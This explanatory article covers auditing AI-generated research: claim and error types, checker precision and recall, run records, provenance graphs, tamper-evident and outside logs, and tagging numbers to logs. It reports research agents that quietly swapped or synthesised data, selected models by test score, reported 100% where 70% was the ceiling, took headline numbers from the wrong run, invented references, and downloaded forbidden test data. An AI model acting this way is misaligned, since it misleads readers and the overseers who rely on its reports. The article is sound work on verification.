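# Auditing and verifying claims in AI-generated research

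## What an audit of AI-generated research has to establish

In AI-generated research, an AI system, usually a large language model that can write and run code, does much of the work and drafts the paper. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, define an autonomous research agent as a language-model system that carries out at least one stage of research and selects its own next action within that stage. Some agents only propose ideas or search the literature. Others go from a broad topic to a finished manuscript, mostly in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. An auditor splits such a paper into single checkable statements, called claims, and establishes whether anything outside the paper supports each one.

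The number of papers to check is growing fast. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran for 417 hours and produced 166 complete machine learning papers, one every two and a half hours, at about $1,120 each. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received about 9,900 submissions in September 2016 and about 40,400 in September 2026, according to figures relayed in *No. 028* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* (Torres, 2026). Gault (2026) reported that submissions had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up, so in October the server limited each submitter to two papers a month. It still received 42,000 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The arXiv counts include both human-written and AI-generated papers, so they measure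 the load on readers better than the share of AI work.

A fluent paper is weak evidence of sound work, since a language model can write just as fluently about an experiment that never ran. Better evidence comes from the artifacts, which are everything a study produces besides the paper, such as code, data, configuration files, logs and result files. A record that links a result to the code, data, settings and run that produced it is called the result's provenance. One especially useful artifact is the trace, the full step-by-step log of what the agent did, including failed and discarded runs, but auditors often don't have it. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with traces or with the random seeds (the starting values that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

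A claim that the code, data or logs contradict is a fabrication, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Intent is hard to establish for a language model, and an auditor usually does not need to establish it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written reports with the code released alongside them, and notes that the same mismatch can come from a failed run, a half-finished implementation or an agent that polished its story to persuade. The study set aside 92 of its initial 188 repositories (the folders of code and results that go with papers) as unverifiable, in most cases because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. Finding a claim unverifiable is different from finding it wrong, but a reader should not rely on the claim in either case.

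### From idea to paper, and where errors enter

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a good example of a full research agent. Given a subfield of machine learning, the system lists research ideas with a plan for testing each, then searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work. It then writes code and runs experiments in four stages: a first working version, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which are runs with one component removed to see what that component contributed. At each stage it tries many variants and starts the next stage from the best-performing one. It takes notes after every experiment. Finally, it fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots, adds citations and passes the draft to an automated reviewer. One of three papers made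 this way scored high enough to pass peer review at a conference workshop. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* reports developer Jeff Clune's estimate that that paper took 15 hours and about $140 to produce.

Different errors enter at different steps of this process. Bad references tend to appear when a system writes its bibliography from the model's memory. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) audited 75 papers from five agents, and most of the invented references it found came from two agents that did this.

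The method and data can depart from the plan during coding. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports controlled tests of two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. Both often reduced the dataset they were given, or generated a new one, without disclosing it in the paper. In one run, described in the 2025 preprint of the same title, Agent Laboratory built a synthetic dataset and logged the reason as faster training or prototyping. Doing this is sensible in a first draft of an experiment, but it becomes an error when the paper reports the resulting number without the explanation.

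Reported results can also be inflated by the way they were selected. Machine learning researchers normally fit a model on training data, choose between versions on validation data, and keep the test data back for one final score. Luo and colleagues checked whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist followed that last rule. They took sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on training and validation scores, and then reversed the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst test result. An agent that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% afterwards. The AI Scientist had never picked the lowest-ranked candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. This happened because both systems give the test results to the component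 that scores candidates. A test score selected this way comes out too high, because the chosen candidate is likely to have scored well partly by luck.

Even when the experiments are sound, the write-up can misstate them. In The AI Scientist, the model that writes the paper receives summaries from all four experimental stages, and Meng and colleagues found that it sometimes took its headline number from the wrong stage. On a task about placing language models on graphics processors, the selected solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score from an ablation run. Another agent, AutoResearchClaw, writes its code and its paper in separate phases, and the writing phase has no access to the code's logic. Its papers contained made-up algorithm names and descriptions of methods the code did not use.

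### Four kinds of claim

Meng and colleagues sort checkable statements into four kinds, as part of a standard they call Chain-of-Evidence. Each kind needs different evidence.

A citation claim attributes something to earlier work. An audit has to establish that the work exists in a scholarly database and that its content matches what the paper attributes to it. A citation can meet only one of these conditions, as when a real DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) accompanies an invented description.

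A numerical claim, such as an accuracy of 87.3%, needs a recorded output that contains the value. This can be an execution log, a measurement, or a simulation result. The paper must also correctly describe what the value measures. One audited paper presented a cost as a score where higher is better, so the baseline's 1035.1 looked like the best result in the comparison when it was the worst.

A methodological claim describes what was done, and the evidence for it is the code that does it. Papers always leave out details, so Meng and colleagues counted a mismatch only where the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code. One paper, for instance, described a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and compares them, but the code used a greedy rule, which takes whichever step looks best at the moment.

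A conclusion claim ("outperforms the baseline by 5%") has to follow from numerical and methodological claims by reasoning that another person can retrace, since no single log line can support it. Any error in those claims carries over to the conclusion, and the reasoning can introduce another. Meng and colleagues mention a paper that claimed "sub-millisecond latency" although its own results table gave 7.9 milliseconds.

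The scheme does not cover everything in a paper. Checking qualitative observations and theoretical properties takes expert judgment, and the claim checker that Meng and colleagues built into their agent did not flag loose praise such as "near-optimal".

### Types of error

The table lists seven types of error, with the step at which each usually enters and the kind of claim it damages.

| Error | What has gone wrong | Where it enters | Claim affected |
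|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused source | The cited work does not exist, or does not support the statement | Literature search, write-up | Citation |
| Misreported number | No run produced the value, or it belongs to a different run | Write-up | Numerical |
| Code that differs from the described method | The code omits, bypasses or replaces a step in the description | Coding, write-up | Methodological |
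| Substituted data | The code uses a subset, an altered copy or synthetic data, with no disclosure in the paper | Coding | Methodological, numerical |
| Data leakage | Information from the test data reaches the training or selection of a model and inflates its score | Coding, selection | Numerical, conclusion |
| Selective reporting | Favourable runs, metrics or benchmarks appear in the paper and the others do not | Selection | Conclusion |
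| Unsupported conclusion | The results, even if accurate, do not imply the statement | Write-up | Conclusion |

The types overlap. An agent that picks its model by test score leaks test information into the selection, and if it then leaves the losing runs out of the paper, it also reports selectively. Other researchers use different categories. In the deployment that Tang and colleagues describe, volunteers reviewed 140 of the 166 papers against a list of eight failure modes, which included spurious novelty and mathematical errors.

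### Re-execution, replication and correctness

Re-execution means running the original code again on the original data and comparing the output with the paper. Replication means testing the same claim with new code, new data or a new analysis. Correctness means that the claim is true, and both re-execution and replication are meant to give evidence about it. People often use "reproducible" for all three, but a result can have one without the others.

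In one run reported by Luo and colleagues, the AI Scientist's task was to sort sequences of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule. Without telling the system, the researchers had flipped 30% of the labels in the training, validation and test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would therefore agree with only 70% of the test labels, the ceiling for any honest method. The AI Scientist reported 100%. The researchers found that in this run and four others, the system had used a subsample of the supplied data or synthesised its own.

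If an auditor runs that code again, it will load or generate the same convenient data and, barring some randomness, print 100% again, so the paper passes re-execution. A second researcher who writes new code and tests it on the full supplied test set will score at most about 70%, so the replication fails. The claim that the method classifies this benchmark perfectly is false, but repeat runs of the original code would never have revealed that. Re-running also fails to expose hard-coded results, because a script that prints a number someone typed in will print it every time.

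Code can reproduce a report's numbers without supporting its claims. Of the 96 repositories that Shen and colleagues could audit, 33 reproduced the reported numbers, but in 8 of those the code did not support the claims. A failure to reproduce a number also doesn't necessarily refute the claim. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but rerunning the code gave only 30.66 because the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. Shen and colleagues recorded that check as blocked because they could neither confirm nor refute the claim without the model.

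Replication is stronger evidence than re-execution because it does not reuse everything the first team built. It can still mislead when both teams share a mistaken assumption or a flawed benchmark.

### Measuring how well a checker works

Some checks, such as looking up a DOI, are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code performs them without a model's judgment and gives the same verdict each time. An AI auditor performs the others. It is a language model or agent that reads the paper, and the artifacts if it has them, and reports errors. For either kind of checker, recall is the share of real errors it finds, precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items it wrongly flags.

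If a paper has 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, a checker with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate will catch 12 of the wrong claims and also flag 8 of the 80 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is 12 out of 20, or 60%, so two in five flags are false alarms. Of the 80 claims that pass, 8 are still wrong, so passing the check lowers a claim's chance of being wrong from 20% to 10%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 84%, only four points higher than a checker would score by flagging nothing.

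Precision also depends on how common errors are in the first place, the base rate. If p is the share of claims that are wrong, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The same checker's precision drops to 24% when only 5% of claims are wrong, so about three in four flags are false alarms. When half the claims are wrong, precision rises to 86%. Researchers often test checkers on sets where half the items contain an error, as Luo and colleagues did with their AI auditor. Precision will be lower than in those tests in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

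High recall alone means little, since an auditor can achieve it by flagging everything. Shen and colleagues adapted the auditor from Luo and colleagues to look for mismatches between reports and code, a job it was not designed for. It flagged all 28 repositories that had a mismatch (100% recall), but its accuracy was 31%. These figures imply that it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories and cleared only 2 of the 68 without a mismatch, so its verdicts were almost useless for deciding which repositories to distrust.

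## Recording experiments so that others can check them

Checks often fail because the material they need is missing, as it was for most of the repositories that Shen and colleagues could not verify. An auditor can sometimes ask for a missing dataset, but the random seed of a finished run and the attempts that crashed before it are usually lost unless software recorded them while the agent was working.

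### One run record

A run is one execution of an experiment. The table below is an invented record of a run in which a research agent trained an image classifier. The result, 91.4% accuracy, appears in the third figure of the agent's paper. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes a record format for research agents that has most of the table's fields.

| Field | Entry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
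| Run and parent | run-0147, started from run-0139 | Places the run in the history of attempts |
| Code version | Git commit 7c1e09a, no unsaved changes | Retrieves the exact code |
| Data | Training and test files, with a hash of each | Shows whether the run used the stated data |
| Configuration | Learning rate 0.001, 20 passes over the data | Allows a repeat with the same settings |
| Seed | 3 | Repeats the same random choices |
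| Environment | Python and library versions, type of processor | Rebuilds the software the code needs |
| Model and prompts | Version of the agent's language model, its settings, full text of each prompt and reply | Shows what led the agent to this experiment |
| Outputs | metrics.json (accuracy 0.914), console log, saved model | Supplies the number to compare with the paper |
| Other attempts | 12 runs completed, 5 crashed, all kept | Shows what the paper left out |
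| Human interventions | A named researcher told the agent to drop a second dataset | Separates the agent's choices from a person's |
| Selection rule | Highest validation accuracy of the 12; test set scored once | Shows whether selection inflated the score |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. An auditor can hash the public copy of a dataset and compare the result with the hash recorded during the run to see whether the run used the same file. This would have exposed the undisclosed subsets and synthetic datasets that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found in agent-written papers. The check only works if the software hashed the data that the code loaded, and not an unused file in the folder.

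A change in the software environment can stop an experiment's code from running. In one test in the *XScientist* paper, a script from a published study crashed because an old spreadsheet library called a function that Python 3.13 no longer has. Without the version numbers, an auditor could easily mistake this kind of crash for a fault in the research.

An ordinary program's code and settings are enough to explain what happened, but an agent also uses a language model to choose which experiment to run, and the same prompt can lead to a different choice under another model version. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) therefore recommends recording the model's version, the exact input it received, its settings, the rule that turned its output into a decision, and the action that followed.

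The record should include failed runs because a reader who sees only the successful one cannot tell whether the agent changed its metric halfway or dropped a baseline that did badly. It should also include the rule for selecting the reported run, since a paper can describe "best of 12 by validation score" and "best of 12 by test score" in the same words. The rule is more credible if the agent chose it before seeing any results, but Luo warns that a timestamp in the project's own records cannot establish that.

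Human interventions are hard to record accurately because decisions and corrections often involve several participants. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message between a scientist and a team of AI agents during more than 50 hours of X-ray experiments. Language models then labelled who had proposed, decided or corrected each step and linked decisions to the code edits that implemented them, and people checked samples of the labels. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions drew on someone else's input. Recording only who gave the final command would therefore misattribute much of this work.

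### From a figure back to its data

To check a figure, an auditor also needs the links between records. The W3C, which sets standards for the web, publishes PROV, a general model for such links. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains that PROV has three classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a file. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, such as a person or a program.

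In the invented example, the path back from the figure looks like this:

`figure3.png ← plotting script ← metrics.json ← run-0147 ← code, configuration, training data, test data`

The files are entities, and the plotting and the training run are activities. At each link in the graph, the auditor can compare hashes, open the file or repeat the step. If someone finds a mistake in the test data, the auditor can also follow the links forwards to every run and figure that used the data.

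The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a graph like this that Poolside, a company that trains coding models, uses daily. Every run has an identifier, and all configurations are code in a single repository. Staff can trace an evaluation result to the training run behind it. They can also trace a fragment of training text back through filtering and deduplication to its source document.

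A system can also build the links into each step's identity. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, define the identity of step v as

k(v) = h(s, x, identities of the steps directly before v),

where h is a hash function, s is the specification of the step and x is a hash of its inputs. Changing an early step changes its identity and that of everything downstream, so the system knows what to run again. Unrelated branches keep their identities and their results. Rosen and Rosen tested this on policy memos, so their evidence on scientific work is indirect.

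All of this depends on the graph having the right links. In *AutoResearch*, Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) simulated research projects in which a correction should have invalidated some statements in the manuscript. With 5% of the true links missing, 17.2% of the invalid statements still counted as sound. With 10% missing, 24.2% did. These shares are larger than the shares of missing links because a claim may need several pieces of evidence at once, and losing the link to just one can keep the claim from being flagged. False links can also make a claim appear to have other support. The exact percentages come from artificial graphs and will not carry over to real projects, but an auditor should not assume that a claim is safe just because the graph shows no problem with it.

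### Trackers, packages and agent-specific designs

Established tools already store much of this information. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares these tools by the question each is built to answer.

| Tool | What it stores | Question it answers | What an auditor may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing software, such as OpenTelemetry | Model calls and tool calls, with their timing | Which call happened next? | The claim that depends on a call |
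| Experiment trackers, such as MLflow | Runs, with parameters, metrics and files | Which run produced this metric? | The reason the agent chose that run |
| Version control, such as Git for code and DVC for data | Successive versions of files | What changed between two versions? | Whether a version failed, and who rejected it |
| Research packages, such as RO-Crate | A study's files with machine-readable descriptions | How did this final object come about? | Anything that nobody put in the package |

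Laboratories can fill the gaps with tags, file names and commit messages. But as Yin and colleagues point out, each laboratory does this in its own way, so an outside auditor has to learn each system.

Newer designs turn these local habits into standard records. *PROV-AGENT* extends the W3C PROV model to cover prompts, responses and decisions. Yin and colleagues propose a format that gives every claim its own identifier, so that evidence and verdicts can be attached to it. The format can also export to PROV and RO-Crate. XScientist stores hypotheses, attempts, claims and reviews as separate objects. It records each correction as a new object that points to the old one, and it keeps failed attempts in the history.

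Such formats may not catch more tampering than Git does. Luo made 20 intact packages from real runs on a breast cancer dataset, then damaged copies of each in six ways, for example by altering the code or changing a metric. XScientist's combined checks, plain Git and a simple list of file hashes each rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted all 20 originals. XScientist's checks also identified the problem, such as an experiment listed as its own parent, while Git could only show which file had changed. A team that already commits everything to Git therefore has most of the protection against altered files, though its auditors will have to work out what each change means.

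### What research agents release

Developers release much less than these formats can hold. Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate works and read 26 in full, 24 of which described systems that can run.

| Released or disclosed | Systems (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one point where a human steps in | 21 | 88% |
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| Rule for selecting results | 16 | 67% |
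| Seeds or traces | 9 | 38% |

The last row counts systems that released either seeds or traces, so the share with a full trace may be lower than 38%. The figure is similar (42%) among the 19 systems for AI and machine learning research. The row on selection rules is less certain. When a second person coded ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two coders agreed 90% of the time on released artifacts but only 60% on selection. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs, so 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems with working public code.

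### Who writes the log

A trace is weaker evidence when the agent under audit wrote it. An agent with write access to its own folder can delete the log of a bad run or type a number into a results file. It may also fail to record something. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes integrity from completeness, which people often confuse. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry.

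Hashes help reveal whether a record has been altered. In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing entry 40 alters all the hashes that follow. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, uses a related structure, a tree of hashes. According to *Right to History* (2026), the tree allows short proofs that an entry is in the log and that the operator isn't keeping two conflicting versions. For a log of 80 million events, such a proof is about 3 kilobytes.

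But someone who controls the entire log can rewrite it and recompute every hash, as Luo acknowledges for XScientist. To prevent this, someone outside the project has to keep a copy of an earlier hash. Append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, gives similar protection if the agent and its operator cannot switch it off. Neither measure ensures that the log is complete or accurate. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The chain will still verify if the agent never logged a failed run or logged a false number in the first place.

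Checking that a record is complete requires a second record from a different source. *Hearsay* (2026) describes one for the harness, the program around a language model that sends it prompts and carries out its actions. Because the harness has to call the model, a separate process outside the harness's control can record every request and reply. That process chains the entries together, and a public service timestamps the latest one. A program then compares the two records. Anything missing from the harness's record is an omission, and anything found only there is a fabrication or a rewrite. The comparison has to be automatic, because people who were just given the outside log to read answered questions about the run no better than before.

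An outside log doesn't verify the content of the messages it records. If the model replied that accuracy was 91.4%, the log proves only that the model gave that reply. To check the number, an auditor needs output that the computing environment captured directly from the program that calculated it. Records from a cluster's job scheduler can be useful in the same way. If they list 40 training jobs and the agent's record lists 12, someone has to account for the other 28. Even then, as Zhao notes of outside records in general, the auditor cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

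### Does a better trace help an auditor?

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, though it calls for some caution because the same team built the research agent of that name and ran the tests. The agent works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. After every query to one of its component agents, it saves the conversations, intermediate results and settings. Git tracks the code, data and figures, with each commit labelled by round and query. An AI auditor can then search the whole history, usually with read-only access.

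For the first test, the researchers used reports by three systems on classifying variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, the research agent Kosmos, and a general coding agent that they prompted repeatedly. They took 50 claims from each report and corrupted 25, using eight kinds of change, including altered numbers, invented validation steps and deleted caveats. They did this five times with different selections of claims. Claude models inserted the errors, and GPT-5.6 models looked for them with and without access to the trace.

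The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and wrongly flagged one sound claim would score 0.96. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have perfect recall but only 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67.

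The strongest auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's trace but only 0.268 with the report alone, which is lower than it would have scored by flagging everything. A score that low means it missed most of the 25 errors, and if at least half of its flags were right, it found only about four or five. Report-only scores for Kosmos and the coding agent were also low, at 0.135 and 0.315.

Auditors also did worse with the traces of the other two systems than with DiscoveryAgent's, and the gap was wider for the two weaker auditor models. The traces usually contained the evidence, but it was hard to find. Kosmos's report gave the share of stars with data in one colour band as 58.7%, when it was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught the error, because the obvious summary file didn't include the true value and only pointed to another file that did. The coding agent's report dropped a warning that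 the same validation data was used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three audits missed this because the relevant facts were spread across separate experiments.

Some of the gap might come from easier errors in DiscoveryAgent's reports, but its advantage remained after Queen and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which other language models rated without knowing which system each error came from. A more important limitation is that the researchers corrupted the reports and left the traces alone, so the correct answer was always in the traces. The test therefore measures how well an auditor can spot a report that departs from an accurate trace. It does not cover faulty experiments that the report describes accurately, or false traces. The researchers also made half the claims wrong, which raises precision.

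In the second test, eight machine learning researchers had an hour to find errors in an agent-written paper that contained 36 planted ones. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the trace and an AI auditor to question about it. The first group found one planted error between them (an average of 0.25 each), and the second group averaged 3.5. This 14-fold difference rests on very small numbers. The code-only group also wasn't allowed to use any AI tools, so the study can't separate the value of the trace from the value of an AI assistant. Even the better group found only about a tenth of the planted errors per person.

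The auditors also found errors that nobody had planted. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with "CD" counted as related. This undermined that round's conclusion. In another project, the agent had to predict how mutations affect proteins and was instructed not to download the test data. An AI auditor traced some stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round in which it happened. Queen and colleagues restored the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and resumed from round 6. Further audits found no test data in the later rounds, and the team did not have to redo the first five.

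## Tying each reported number to the code and log behind it

Even with a full trace, an auditor may have to search hundreds of files to find where one number came from. An executable paper links each result to the code that produced it. The author writes instructions instead of typing numbers and pasting in tables and figures, and a program runs the code and inserts the results each time it builds the document. This prevents anyone from mistyping a result or forgetting to update it after the experiment changes.

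For example, Sweave is a tool for papers whose statistics are in the programming language R. In a Sweave file, a sentence about the image classifier in the invented run record would look like this:

`The classifier reaches \Sexpr{round(100 * accuracy, 1)}\% accuracy.`

The program replaces the instruction with the current value of `accuracy`, as a percentage with one decimal place. The reader sees "91.4%".

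### From literate programming to executable papers

The idea comes from literate programming, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1984. A single file holds both a program and its explanation, and separate tools extract the code and typeset the text. In the early 1990s the geophysicist Jon Claerbout and his group at Stanford did something similar for research reports, letting readers delete a figure and rebuild it from the code and data with a standard command. Sweave followed in 2002, and its successor knitr, from 2012, added other programming languages and could save the results of slow computations between builds.

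Some papers link figures to the code that produced them. In *The ALPS project release 2.0* (2011), a paper about physics software, clicking on either of two figures downloads the workflow and parameters that produced it. showyourwork, a more recent tool from astronomy, builds an entire paper from a public repository and puts an icon beside each figure that links to its script. Research groups can also set rules for connecting results to code. Under the rules in *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025), a physics collaboration's instructions for running a workflow should reduce to a single command, which must be equivalent to the one that produced the results in the article.

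Experiments that take a lot of time or compute limit how much a build can rerun. If a model took a week to train, retraining it after every text edit is impractical, so the build usually starts from a saved results file. Provenance records then have to link that file to the run that produced it.

### What happened when researchers re-ran published notebooks

The most common document similar to an executable paper is the computational notebook, usually in the Jupyter format. It consists of cells of text and code, with each code cell's output saved underneath. Authors can run the cells in any order, and the file keeps each cell's most recent output, so the saved output may not match what the visible code produces.

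*A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, by Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, gives a small example in which a notebook's first cell sets a variable to 0, the second adds 1 and the third displays the value. The saved output is 2 because the notebook's author ran the second cell twice, but anyone who runs the notebook from top to bottom will get 1.

They then tried to run 863,878 notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 24% finished without an error, and only 4% gave the same results as before. The 4% figure is low partly because even a changed date counted as a different result. The share rises to about 15% with more software libraries installed in advance and a comparison that ignores such details and all differences between images. Many of the notebooks were also coursework or rough drafts, not meant as a scientific record.

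Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested notebooks that accompany published papers. Of the 22,578 written in Python, 15,817 listed the libraries they needed in a standard file, and those libraries could still be installed for 10,388. Of these, 1,203 ran to the end, and 879 gave identical results. Results therefore matched for 73% of the notebooks that ran to the end, but most notebooks failed before there was any result to compare.

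Missing data is another common obstacle. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) examined 19 notebooks by hand and fully reproduced two. Of the 15 that definitely failed, 11 needed data files that were neither in the repository nor linked from the paper. Code outside notebooks often fails to run too. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021), which mostly covered social science, 25% of shared code ran without cleanup.

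These studies mainly measure the habits of human researchers, so the rates may not apply to AI agents. But they show that putting code and results in the same file doesn't guarantee that the code still produces the results. A build that starts from an empty environment and stops at the first error gives much better evidence that it does.

### Checking one number

A language model that drafts a paper usually writes its numbers as ordinary text. A system can still tie them to evidence by making the model attach a tag that names the source of each number, which ordinary code then checks. ScientistOne, the research agent that Meng and colleagues built, works this way. In its tag format, the sentence about the classifier might read:

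`The classifier reaches 91.4% accuracy on the test set. {source: "experimental_log.md:212"}`

Line 212 of the log, also invented, is:

`run-0147 test_accuracy 0.91376`

The check has four steps:

1. Extract the number and its unit from the sentence: 91.4, percent.
2. Open the log at line 212 and extract the number there: 0.91376.
3. Convert both to the same unit, which makes the logged value 91.376%.
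4. Accept the sentence if the two numbers are close enough, and otherwise flag it.

ScientistOne accepts a relative difference of up to 5%, where

relative difference = |reported − logged| / |logged|.

Here the difference is 0.024 / 91.376, or about 0.03%, so the sentence passes. A stricter rule would allow only for rounding. If the paper prints d decimal places, the rule is

|reported − logged| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ.

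At one decimal place, the two values may differ by at most 0.05 percentage points. The table shows the result of applying each rule to several versions of the sentence.

| Accuracy in the paper | Relative difference | 5% rule | Rounding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.4% (correct) | 0.03% | Accept | Accept |
| 94.1% (two digits swapped) | 3.0% | Accept | Flag |
| 95.9% (inflated) | 4.95% | Accept | Flag |
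| 97.4% (inflated further) | 6.6% | Flag | Flag |

The 5% rule is too loose for this kind of claim. It would let the paper report 95.9%, which would understate the classifier's error rate by more than half. In this field, an improvement of one or two points can be the main result. A wide tolerance makes sense for comparing two separate runs, which can differ by chance, but when the paper and the log describe the same run, their numbers should differ only by rounding. The rounding rule will flag a few honest approximations, such as "about 90%", but a person can clear those quickly.

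The check can also match the wrong quantity. ScientistOne allows for slightly misplaced tags by searching three lines on either side of the named line. If line 211 held a validation accuracy of 0.921, a paper could report 92.1% as its test accuracy and pass under either rule. A tag that named the run and the field (`run-0147`, `test_accuracy`) would be safer than a line number if the check also compared the field with the sentence's wording.

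### Links and tags for AI authors

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early system of this kind. Given a dataset, a language model chooses a hypothesis, writes the analysis code and drafts the paper, all in about an hour. Before the model writes the results section, the software gives every number in the earlier outputs a unique label. The model must link each number it writes to the matching label, and ordinary code checks that every number has a link to the right value.

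Some numbers in a paper don't appear in any output because the author derived them from others. For these, the model writes a formula and an explanation, and the software does the arithmetic. For example, if a regression coefficient is 0.405, the model can write exp(0.405) and explain that this is the odds ratio, and the paper will show 1.5. If the model can't find a required value, it is instructed to write "[unknown]", which makes the software abandon the entire project. This rule is blunt, but it gives the model an alternative to inventing a number.

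The finished paper keeps the links, so a reader can click from a number to its formula, then to the table, the output file and finally the lines of code that produced the file.

Ifargan and colleagues report no comparison of error rates with and without the links, but their earlier results suggest what kinds of error the links would not catch. Before adding the links, they checked ten papers that the system had written about two public datasets. The tables matched the analysis in all ten, but two papers had serious errors. One drew conclusions that went beyond its analysis, and the other analysed the data wrongly and reported unfounded associations between politicians' social media contacts and their parties. The error rates are out of date, since the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

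The Chain-of-Evidence standard requires every claim, numerical or not, to be traceable to an original source through a recorded chain of supporting claims and evidence. It applies to research papers written by people or machines. Meng and colleagues compare it to ACID, a set of four properties that make database transactions reliable. Like ACID, it defines what a system must guarantee without prescribing how to implement it.

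ScientistOne is meant to meet the standard while writing. It starts with an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, a score file, a reference or an ablation result. Ordinary code checks that each tagged source exists and that the headline score is the score of the selected run. The second check targets the error that The AI Scientist made when it took its headline number from an ablation. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggeration, and another call rewrites the outline. After at most two rounds, the system writes the paper, or stops if too few claims have support.

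Turning the outline into prose can introduce new errors, so a component called the Claim Verifier checks the draft again. It compares numbers with the log. For descriptions of methods, it looks for overlap between the paper's wording and the log's. This is weaker evidence, because a log can contain the right words without the code doing what they describe. In the 75-paper audit, one ScientistOne paper described a search guided by a language model, but its code made no language model calls.

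The numerical check extracted 639 numerical claims from 15 papers and matched 627 of them (98.1%) to the logs. Meng and colleagues inspected the other 12 and found at most two to four real mismatches. Most of the rest were extraction errors, such as treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result, or reading the subscript k−1 as the number −1. Some of the 627 could still be wrong, because a match only required a value within 5% at the tagged place in the log.

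ScientistOne removes the tags from the final paper, so readers need the tagged draft and the log to repeat the check. Readers of a paper written by data-to-paper can start from the paper itself.

There is some evidence that systems which keep such links produce papers that are easier to check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces XCIENTIST, a system that links sources, design changes, code and experiments. It is unrelated to the XScientist record format. Wang, Li and colleagues audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other research agents on three machine learning tasks, with the same limited effort for each, and separated confirmed mismatches from claims they could not verify. The counts below are totals across the three tasks for claims based on experiments.

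| | Claims | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 (0.7%) | 7 (5%) |
| Three other agents | 171 | 6 (3.5%) | 52 (30%) |

Most of the difference is in the last column. Better links greatly reduced the number of claims an auditor had to leave undecided, but there were too few confirmed mismatches to tell whether better links also made claims more accurate. XCIENTIST's developers ran the audit themselves, and each agent's claims came from its own projects, so the comparison is only rough.

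### Consistent and correct

A number can match its source and still appear in a false sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which The AI Scientist had to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new method raised accuracy but also required more computation. Its paper still claimed "improved training efficiency" and gave the accuracy as evidence. Checking the accuracy figure against its source would not catch this error, because that check doesn't test whether accuracy is evidence of efficiency.

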